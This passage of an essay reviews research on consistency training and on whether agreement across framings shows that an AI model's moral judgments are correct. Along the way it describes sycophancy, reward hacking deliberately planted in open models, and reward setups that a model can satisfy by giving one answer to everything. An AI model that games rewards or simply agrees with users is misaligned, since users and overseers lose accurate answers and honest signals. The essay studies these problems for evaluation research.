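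*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports an experiment with output training on factual questions. The recorded answers to plain questions, which served as training targets, were correct 45% of the time for a small Gemma model and 53% of the time for a larger Llama model. After training, the models resisted wrong suggestions much better, but their accuracy on plain questions changed by no more than five percentage points.

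### Faults that are already stable

A model that switches between two verdicts has no single plain answer, so some methods sample several answers and train the model on the highest-scoring one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and that the increase grows with the number of samples. Selection makes the fault rarer if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show it.

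Suppose that a model answers "leave it alone" with probability 0.6 and "step in" with probability 0.4, and that each answer's score is the probability the model gives it. A developer who samples three answers will select "leave it alone" unless all three are "step in", so the chance of selecting it is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

The model's verdict was to leave it alone 60% of the time, and the training data will give that same verdict about 94% of the time. The error rate therefore rises from 60% to about 94% if leaving it alone is wrong, and falls from 40% to about 6% if it is right.

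Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, also tried seven consistency methods on 108 open models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. The methods mostly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task instead of doing it, and a general tendency to misbehave that models pick up from narrow training on, for example, reckless financial advice. The most effective methods reduced these two faults in about three quarters or more of the runs. Every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, and the share of runs that improved ranged from 12% to 42%.

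The seven methods included the two that reduced sycophancy in the Google DeepMind study, but the models were different. Africa and Mani had trained theirs to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, so agreeing with users was already a stable behavior. They suggest that consistency training removes faults that come and go and strengthens those that are stable. The selection proof explains only part of this pattern, because answers with higher scores were usually no more or less likely to show a fault. Much of the reduction in unstable faults came from retraining the models on their own answers without selection.

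None of the faults was a moral bias, but a bias towards inaction that appears under nearly every wording would be stable in the same sense. The training might remove a bias that appears only when the question ends in "yes or no".

### Correct suggestions and wrong ones

In the example of Maria, an ideal model would learn to resist a mistaken opinion and still accept a correct one. Gupta and colleagues tested for this ability on factual multiple-choice questions, comparing four ways of making a model answer the same way with and without a cue. Two were the output and activation methods already described. The third matches the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each part of the question. In the fourth, rate matching, the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for giving the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

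The training set had 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training, and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model followed the suggestion before and after training.

| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
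|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. The largest difference between the two drops was seven points, and in that case correct suggestions lost more influence.

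Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if it reduces how often a model follows wrong cues by at least five points and reduces how often it follows correct cues by at most half as much. No method came close when they pooled the results over several wordings and positions of the cue. The drop for correct cues was 1.10 to 1.36 times the drop for wrong cues, except with output training on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because the model followed wrong cues almost as often as before.

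The training gave the models no incentive to pick out the correct suggestions. A person who overlooks the right answer can often recognise it when somebody points it out, and a selective model would do the same. One could defend the trained models on the ground that the suggestions in training weren't worth following, since only 239 of the 1,213 were correct, roughly what random guessing would achieve, and a bare "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason for B. But even when the suggestion was correct, the recorded answer often disagreed with it, in 144 of the 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

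Using an answer key to improve the training targets does not by itself teach a model when to accept a suggestion. In one variant of output training, Gupta and colleagues used the answer key to keep correct targets, replace wrong targets when the suggestion was right, and drop the rest. On Gemma, the new targets preserved more of the influence of both correct and wrong suggestions, and the ratio was still 1.06. On Llama, the variant did not clearly reduce how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

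Output training also made both models worse at resisting bad arguments. The rate at which Llama followed a misleading argument for a wrong option rose from 51% to 74%, and Gemma's rate rose from 74% to 82%. The other three methods lowered these rates. If output training had the same effect on moral questions, a model might learn to ignore "I think he did nothing wrong" but become easier to mislead with a bad argument excusing him.

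These were small models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, that answered with a letter and no reasoning. Gupta and colleagues had not planned the comparison in the table in advance. But they cite a test by Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer, after training equivalent to output training.

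### Cues in a new place

Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue elsewhere in the test questions, most of the benefit of training disappeared. For Llama, each method removed the following share of the cases in which a wrong cue had misled the original model. A negative figure means the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original did.

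| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Activations | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Attention | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Rate matching | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

The pattern on Gemma was similar. Rate matching seemed to hold up better there too, but mostly because the trained model had become biased towards the letter D, which it chose on 54% of the plain questions. A model that leans towards D will appear to resist suggestions of A, B and C. On a stricter count that corrects for this, rate matching reduced how often the model followed wrong cues at the end of the prompt by only 10%.

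Training with cues in all four positions made output training work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the training's effect on cues at the beginning. A developer can therefore train a model to ignore more framings, but has to test each one. People who ask for moral advice may well describe what happened first and give their own opinion last, so a test that puts the opinion first could make a model look much steadier than it is in use.

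The training also appears to have weakened the signal from cues without removing the components that carry it to the answer. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few such components. When they reset these to their values without the cue, 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors disappeared, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen components.

### A reward for agreement alone

Rate matching sometimes failed altogether. Gupta and colleagues tried seven learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) on Gemma, and at five of them the model gave the same letter, or no readable answer, on at least 95% of the questions. They excluded these runs. But a model that always answers D still meets the rate-matching objective, because it gives the suggested letter equally often with and without the cue.

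Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, prove that any reward for agreement alone has this weakness. They train models on geometry problems that include a picture, and they show each problem with the original picture and with a rotated copy. Suppose a developer rewards only consistency:

reward = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they differ

The highest average reward a model can earn is 1. A model that ignores the problem and always answers 60° earns this maximum because its two answers always match, even if the correct answer is 27° and it is wrong every time. A model that solves every problem earns the same reward, so training on this reward does not favor it over the first model. Likewise, a model that judges every action permissible would earn the maximum reward on moral questions.

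Output training is less prone to this collapse because its targets are the model's recorded answers to plain questions. If "wrong" is the recorded answer to some of them, the model cannot reach the lowest loss by outputting "permissible" for all of them. But training on these fixed targets also preserves the model's existing mistakes.

Zou and colleagues avoid both problems by rewarding correct answers and adding a bonus only when both answers are correct and agree. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a correct answer for the original and the rotated picture, and λ is the size of the bonus, the expected reward per answer is

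(p₀ + p₁)/2 + λp₀p₁

With λ at 0.5, as in the paper, a model that is right 80% of the time on both pictures scores 0.8 + 0.32 = 1.12. A model that is always right on the original but right only 60% of the time on the rotated copy has the same average accuracy but scores 0.8 + 0.30 = 1.10. A model that is always wrong scores zero, however consistent it is. The maximum score requires being right on both pictures. When only one answer can be correct, two correct answers must agree, so the bonus rewards being right on both pictures rather than consistency alone.

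In a comparison of rewards, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 54.9% across a range of visual tests after ordinary training for correct answers, 55.2% with a bonus for agreement whether or not the answers were right, and 57.5% with a bonus only for correct agreement. The model given the bonus for any agreement didn't collapse, so the proof shows that collapse can happen under such a reward, not that it always will. The size of the difference between the two bonus versions is a little uncertain, because they have identical scores on all three measures of one test, which could be a copying error.

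Zou and colleagues also had to decide which problems keep the same answer after rotation. They removed questions with words such as "left" or "top", which cut the set from about 8,000 problems to about 7,000. A developer of a moral adviser would need a similar filter for changes of wording, but morally relevant changes are much harder to recognise than words about direction or position.

### Why moral questions lack the remedy

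The remedy works only if a computer can check each answer against a key, such as 27° for a geometry problem. For the trolley problem, the developer would have to enter "right" or "wrong" as the answer. Training would then teach the model to hold the developer's opinion consistently, and users who deferred to the model would be deferring to the developer.

A developer could restrict the answer key to cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as torturing someone for fun. But Huang found that framing effects are largest when a model is close to undecided, and people are more likely to dispute those cases too. The key would therefore mostly cover cases where the model's verdicts are already stable. Nobody has shown that training on agreed cases makes a model's verdicts on disputed ones more accurate, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a key for the disputed cases.

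In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small Gemma model's moral judgment without an answer key, by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, writing eight arguments each time. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training favoured the winners. If an argument won in only one order, the comparison counted as a tie.

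| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas depended less than half as much on the order of the options, and its advice became much more direct. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before and accepted the user's assumptions slightly more often. It also became less accurate at identifying the accepted morals of fables. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring correctness, although it tests interpretation at least as much as moral judgment.

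The steadiness didn't extend even to the effect of order on the model's other judgments. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated for quality, the model's preference changed with the order in 38.5% of comparisons, up from about 30%.

This training shows that a model can become steadier on moral questions without becoming a better judge of them, though it was not strictly consistency training because the model had no recorded answers to match. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also reduced order effects without any training, by showing the original model four worked examples before each question. Its verdicts then changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. A low flip rate for the order of options is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a one-sided story.

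### What selective training would need

For factual questions, Gupta and colleagues point to experiments that come closer to teaching models to be selective. In one, by Qian Wang and others, the cue names the correct answer half of the time, and the model earns a reward for answering correctly either way. A model that can recognise a good suggestion therefore does better by judging each cue than by always following or always ignoring it. The trained models kept their performance when the cue was right. Other researchers have trained models on examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion. Both methods depend on knowing which suggestions are correct.

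In the 100-case example, a fully selective model would still make 40 mistakes on the plain questions and 20 when users added a correct opinion, but mistaken opinions would no longer raise the number above 40. A test that uses only mistaken opinions could not distinguish this model from one that ignores users' opinions, because both would make 40 mistakes.

Moral questions allow a weaker kind of selectivity, in which the model learns to respond to reasons and ignore bare opinions. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's bicycle. Adding "I think that was fine" should leave the verdict unchanged, but adding that the neighbour had lent it to him should change it. A developer could label pairs of cases as "same verdict" or "different verdict" and train the model to match the labels. This training would not reward giving every case the same verdict, because a model that did so would fail on every "different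 verdict" pair.

The labels still don't determine which verdicts are right. A judge who permits stealing the bicycle and condemns borrowing it fits the labels as well as a sensible judge does. For any group of yes-or-no cases linked by such labels, exactly two sets of verdicts fit, and each is the reverse of the other. Agreeing on one verdict, such as that stealing the bicycle is wrong, determines the rest of the group.

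If a developer links a disputed case to an agreed one through a chain of these pairs, people who disagree about the case will often disagree about one of the links. For example, the chain from pulling the lever to pushing the man off the footbridge includes a step from killing as a side effect to killing as a means, and someone has to label that step. A consequentialist will label it "same verdict", a defender of double effect will label it "different verdict", and the trained model will give whichever answer its developer chose.

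## When agreement across framings is evidence of truth

Developers have no list of correct answers to disputed moral questions, but they might hope to use agreement across wordings instead. If a model calls an act wrong in the "kill" wording, the "save" wording and three others, its answers resemble the testimony of five witnesses who tell the same story, which usually convinces a court more than one witness does. Philosophers have worked out when this kind of reasoning is sound.

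### Witnesses who tell the same story

In a 1946 book, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could tell many different falsehoods, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several of them told the same one. Lewis compared this coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles.

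*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, including a man called Smith, each initially with a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises to 30%. It rises to 62% if two witnesses independently name him, and to 86% if three do. Agreement raises the probability even though each witness is usually wrong, because they seldom make the same mistake.

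Lewis thought that agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth only if the witnesses are independent and each report has some credibility of its own. Without independence, he argued, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth "if they got together and fudged their stories into agreement" (quoted in Erik Olsson, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, 2002). In 1985, Laurence BonJour accepted the first condition but rejected the second. BonJour thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would point to the truth even if no single report had any credibility on its own.

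Michael Huemer and Olsson showed that Lewis was right, at least on the standard definition of independence. On that definition, once it is settled whether a claim A is true, hearing one report makes the other neither more nor less likely. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of A after two reports = odds before × P(report 1 if A)/P(report 1 if not A) × P(report 2 if A)/P(report 2 if not A)

If a report on its own leaves the probability of A unchanged, its ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. A witness who picks among the ten suspects at random will name Smith 10% of the time whether or not Smith is guilty. Even if twenty such witnesses all named Smith, the probability of his guilt would still be 10%. Huemer later doubted that this definition of independence captures what people mean by the word, and BonJour gradually moved away from his original view.

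### Whether a better fit makes a story more likely

People also judge a story by how well its parts fit together, even when no two witnesses say the same thing. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a better fit does not make a story more likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has added one that could be false, and adding a claim to a list cannot make it more likely that everything on the list is true.

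This argument leaves out the detective's new evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that a longer and more coherent set of claims can be more probable than a shorter one when we count the evidence for every claim. Similarly, a model might permit pulling the lever, forbid pushing the man off the footbridge, and cite the doctrine of double effect to reconcile the two verdicts. The doctrine makes the verdicts fit together better, but if the model has no other support for it, adding it is like the detective inventing a twin without evidence.

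Even when the sources are independent and credible, a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann described two sets of three claims, where the first set is more likely to be true if the sources are poor and the second is more likely if they are good. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. Coherence may still be a rough guide, since the more coherent set was usually more probable in Staffan Angere's computer simulations.

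### One model asked five ways

Suppose that an act is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone consults the model, and that the model judges such acts correctly 70% of the time under any wording. Both figures are invented. The model then calls the act wrong under five wordings. If the five answers were independent, the probability that the act is wrong would be

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.1681 / (0.1681 + 0.0024) ≈ 98.6%

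If the first answer determined the other four, they would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 70%. Perfect consistency training would make a model's answers dependent in this way. Olsson cites a proof by Alvin Goldman that the same holds for witnesses who merely copy another witness.

An ordinary model probably falls between the two. The table assumes that the five answers are copies of a single answer in some share of cases and independent in the rest.

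| Share of cases with copied answers | How often all five answers match | Probability that matching answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 18% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 25% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 59% | 74.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 70.0% |

Copying in a tenth of the cases removes about two fifths of the gain from asking five times. The middle column can also be used to check a model without an answer key. Five independent answers that are each right 70% of the time would all match in 17% of cases. If a model's five answers all match much more often than that, the model either is more than 70% accurate or tends to repeat its mistakes.

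Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four models three times on the same posts about quarrels, and all three verdicts matched for about 92% of the posts. Unless the models were nearly always wrong, independent verdicts would match that often only if each had about a 97% chance of being right, and few people would claim that a chatbot judges quarrels that accurately. Much of the agreement therefore probably comes from what the runs share, such as the model's training.

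*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grew, mistakes that varied from one sample to the next became much rarer, while mistakes that a model made in every sample stayed as common or became more common. Error-detection methods struggled with these repeated mistakes. However, the repeated mistakes often differed between models, and using a second model's internal activations improved detection. A user who wants to check an answer may therefore learn more by asking a different model than by rewording her question, although two models trained on similar texts are not fully independent either.

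Agreement can also make an answer less likely to be right. If a model is right only 40% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, five independent matching answers have just a 12% chance of being right. There is no agreed way to establish whether a given model is right more or less than half the time on disputed moral questions.

### Invariance as a test of the judge

Instead of treating each answer as a separate witness, a user might treat steadiness as a sign that the model is a good judge. Suppose that half of the available models are good moral judges and half are poor, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones pass a test of framing invariance. The probability that a model is good, given that it passes, is

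(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The test is informative because irrelevant features mislead most of the poor judges, and few of the good ones. Now suppose that developers train every model to pass, so that 98% of the good judges and 95% of the poor ones do. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

These rates are also invented, but the same calculation applies to any rates. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is a good judge by the pass rate of good judges divided by the pass rate of poor ones. That ratio is 4 before the training and about 1.03 after it.

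| | Good judge, given a pass | Good judge, given a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No training for invariance | 80% | 20% |
| Training for invariance | 51% | 29% |

Only 3.5% of the models fail after the training, but a failure is still informative. Whatever the rates, it also reveals a mistake if the framing is truly irrelevant. A pass doesn't show that any verdict is correct, and it is weaker evidence about the judge the more directly developers trained for it.

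A developer might reply that the training turns some poor judges into good ones. If it raised the share of good judges from 50% to 60%, a user would have more reason to trust a trained model. But passing the framing test would raise the probability that the model is a good judge only from 60% to 61%. Nearly all of the reason for trust would come from the evidence that the training improves judgment.

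Testers can recover some of the lost information by using framings that developers left out of training. Gupta and colleagues found that training on cues placed before a question had much less effect when the cues came after it. If invariance generalizes this poorly, models with poor moral judgment will keep failing on new framings, so passing on those framings will be stronger evidence of good judgment. This advantage will disappear once developers train on the new framings too.

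### Whether consistent models are more accurate

Researchers can test whether steadier models are better judges by using questions with checkable answers. Forecasting is convenient because the outcome eventually settles each question. If a forecaster gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the mistake is visible before election day. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten logical checks of this kind to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the check closest to framing invariance, a model must give the same probability when a question is reworded.

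Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score on two sets of questions. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. Each cell has two values because they measured inconsistency in two ways.

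| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Same question in other words | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

Overall, consistency was a fairly good sign of accuracy, but consistency under rewording was a weak sign on the news questions. The best single check tested whether the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, equaled the probability of both. A forecaster would struggle to pass this check just by ignoring surface features, because it has to track how events depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models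 are both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o mini a more accurate forecaster by making it more consistent. They asked it several related questions and replaced its forecasts with consistent ones, so that 50% under one wording and 60% under another became roughly 55%. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Most of the forecaster's error may have had nothing to do with wording, in which case the adjustment could remove little of it. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several consistency checks, including the one for rewording.

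An earlier study of moral consistency seems to conflict with the correlations. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had eleven models answer 50,000 reworded moral questions and measured how similar the principles behind each model's answers were. They had no answer key for the moral questions, so they compared consistency with accuracy on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Across nine models they found no significant correlation on either test and concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent problems.

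This conclusion is stronger than nine models can support. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. In the scores that Bonagiri and colleagues published, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag, and the second is as large as several of those in the forecasting study. Their results do show that a more consistent model can be less accurate. On TruthfulQA, Falcon was the most consistent model, with a score of 0.58, but only 34% of its answers were correct. Mistral scored 0.42 for consistency and was correct 57% of the time. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current ones.

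### Searching for the truth by seeking coherence

Some researchers use coherence to find correct answers in the first place. An early method, contrast-consistent search, trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations. The classifier gives each question two probabilities, p⁺ for the version that ends in "yes" and p⁻ for the version that ends in "no". Training reduces the quantity

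loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the classifier gives one of the answers a probability of zero. The method's inventors hoped that few features of a model other than its knowledge would satisfy both requirements.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions. For example, a classifier can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the others. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller one is always zero, so the classifier is perfectly coherent and has zero loss, even though its outputs have nothing to do with the truth.

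The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but training might not produce them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on film reviews, where the classifier was meant to detect whether a review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, many of the classifiers learned to detect the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers learned to predict her opinion. A similar search on moral questions might detect what the user thinks, or what most people think.

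A later method worked much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a whole set of true-or-false labels with a high score on

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently a pretrained model, trained only on a large body of text, can guess each label from all the others. Labeling two different answers to the same sum "true" would be a contradiction. The weight α sets how much predictability counts in the score. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels.

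| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with labels found by coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% |

In these tasks, seeking coherence did almost as well as having an answer key. Most of the success came from mutual predictability, which draws on what the model learned from its texts. Logical consistency mattered less, since removing the penalty for contradictions made the results on misconceptions only moderately worse. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a similar theoretical explanation, in which the pretrained model supplies the prior probabilities and coherence selects the behaviour most likely under them. This resembles Lewis's second condition, because coherence strengthens information the model already has.

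The method fails when the model lacks that information. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and its labels were no better than guesses. In the gender task, the five people who labelled the pairs of texts for comparison were perfectly consistent but right only 60% of the time.

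### From checkable questions to moral ones

Wen and colleagues knew that their method had found the right labels because they could compare them with an answer key. Their closest task to a moral one was deciding which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. Training on labels found by coherence gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual people. But the "correct" answers in the test were majority votes among four people, so the result shows that the method predicts what most people prefer well. The test cannot show whether the majority is right about harmlessness.

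Coherence also depends on how mistakes are distributed in the texts a model learns from. People who get a sum wrong make many different errors, while those who get it right agree, so the correct labels usually fit together best. Moral mistakes may vary less. A model that learned only from the writings of a slave-owning society could probably predict the acceptance of slavery easily, because the writers shared the mistake and defended it with similar arguments. Their agreement would not be independent evidence that they were right.

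Several moral views may also be equally coherent. Philosophers raise a general version of this problem against coherence theories of justification, arguing that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. A consequentialist and a defender of double effect could each label the same trolley cases without contradicting themselves. The score would favour whichever labels were easier to predict with the pretrained model, which is no sign of truth unless coherence makes a moral view correct, as some philosophers believe.

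Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found related problems even without moral questions. They tested several methods that work without correct labels for the task, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less computation. When the task was to sort political statements into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In another test, they mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims intermediate scores, but none did this reliably. A user therefore cannot assume that a coherence-seeking model will be less confident on questions it cannot settle.

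A more hopeful argument is that Lewis required each report to have only some credibility. If human moral writing is right more often than wrong, a pretrained model may have absorbed enough of it for its verdicts to meet that requirement. Making those verdicts more coherent should then reduce scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the texts share. Researchers could test part of this by hiding the accepted verdicts on uncontroversial cases and checking how many a search for coherence recovers. A high score would be encouraging, but the popular and correct verdicts are presumably the same in these cases, so the test could not show whether the search finds correct verdicts or just popular ones.

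## Whether coherence could itself make a moral view correct

A model that had learned to defend slavery without contradicting itself would seem to be coherent and wrong. That description assumes that something besides coherence determines whether a moral view is correct. Many philosophers accept this assumption, but some deny it. If those who deny it are right, a perfectly coherent model could not be morally wrong. The case for deferring to it might then look much stronger, but whether it would be depends on what counts as coherence and whose values have to cohere.

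### How reflective equilibrium works

A widely used method in moral philosophy aims at coherence. John Rawls described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree.

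Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, someone using the method only makes their initial judgments more coherent. In the wide version, which Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and they may revise any of their judgments. Nobody could examine every argument, so Rawls treated wide equilibrium as an ideal that people can only approach.

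Suppose someone thinks it is permissible to pull the lever but wrong to push the man off the footbridge, and reconciles the two verdicts with the doctrine of double effect. She might then read Peter Singer, who argues that people recoil from the push because their ancestors evolved among face-to-face violence, and that this has no moral importance. If he convinces her, she may drop her verdict on the push. Knight adds that she can correct for framing effects in the same way once she learns about them from psychology. Framing invariance is therefore one small part of wide equilibrium.

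An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls consistency "a weak requirement" and says that some of a person's beliefs must also support or explain others. Even this is easy to satisfy in narrow reflective equilibrium. The judge who answers "permissible" to every question needs only the principle that everything is permitted, which explains all her verdicts. In wide reflective equilibrium, she would have to consider the arguments against that principle, though they might not persuade her. Daniels also requires a background theory to have some support apart from the judgments it is meant to support. This matters for chatbots because they can produce a theory to fit almost any set of verdicts.

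### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that the method of reflective equilibrium treats a person's confidence in a judgment as a mark of its credibility, without giving any reason to think that confident judgments are more credible. A person could use the method to organise firm prejudices into a coherent system, and they would still be prejudices. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) give the example of someone whose considered judgments include the belief that killing people at random is morally required. She may be calm and well informed, with nothing to gain. If she follows the method faultlessly and still believes this at the end, her view is in equilibrium, but hardly anyone would call it reasonable.

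Defenders reply that nobody could screen out bad starting points without relying on moral criteria that the process is supposed to examine. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against preselecting judgments. Knight also compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist may follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, which doesn't discredit the procedures.

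The comparison is fair, but it also implies that a good method can deliver a bad result, which is what matters for an AI adviser. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's strongest supporters, accepts that someone can agree that another person searched conscientiously for equilibrium without agreeing that her principles are justified. Baumberger and Brun allow for this by requiring that enough of the final commitments have some credibility independent of their coherence. Lewis set a similar condition for witness reports.

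Rawls lets people discard judgments they make with hesitation. Knight objects with the example of a man with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, confused pull towards equality. If he discards his hesitant judgments at the start, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. Training a model on its most probable answers has a similar effect, because it may remove the less common answer before anyone has asked which is better supported. The model becomes more consistent, but less disagreement remains for people to examine later.

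### Villains who never contradict themselves

R. M. Hare held in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that anyone who makes a moral judgment must accept the same judgment when the roles are reversed. In the earlier terms, he added swapping the agent and the victim to G, the set of changes that should not alter a verdict. A Nazi who says that Jews ought to be killed must therefore agree that he ought to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Most people would back down, but Hare imagined a fanatic who passes this test of consistency because he would sincerely accept his own death and his family's. Hare thought such people were rare, and in later work he tried to show that a fanatic who fully imagined his victims' suffering could not keep his view.

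In 1990, Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent Caligula, a hypothetical man named after the Roman emperor. This Caligula wants only to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, plans well and has no other aim that his cruelty could frustrate. Most people think he is badly mistaken about how to live, but it is hard to say what his mistake is if his beliefs and aims all fit together.

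Realists can answer that Caligula is wrong about a moral fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes realism as the view that facts about what people ought to do are prior to and independent of what anyone thinks. Constructivists hold that judgments about what people ought to do are correct because of what people believe, desire or choose. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Sharon Street defends a version she calls Humean constructivism, after David Hume. On her account, a claim about a person's reasons is true if it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other values. Nothing in Caligula's values counts against torture, so he has reason to torture and makes no mistake by the standards of his own values.

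Street does not excuse him, since other people's values give them every reason to stop him and lock him up. She denies only that he has overlooked a reason that applied to him. The conclusion may also sound worse than it is because readers picture an ordinary man, who would almost certainly have some attachment or principle that his cruelty violates.

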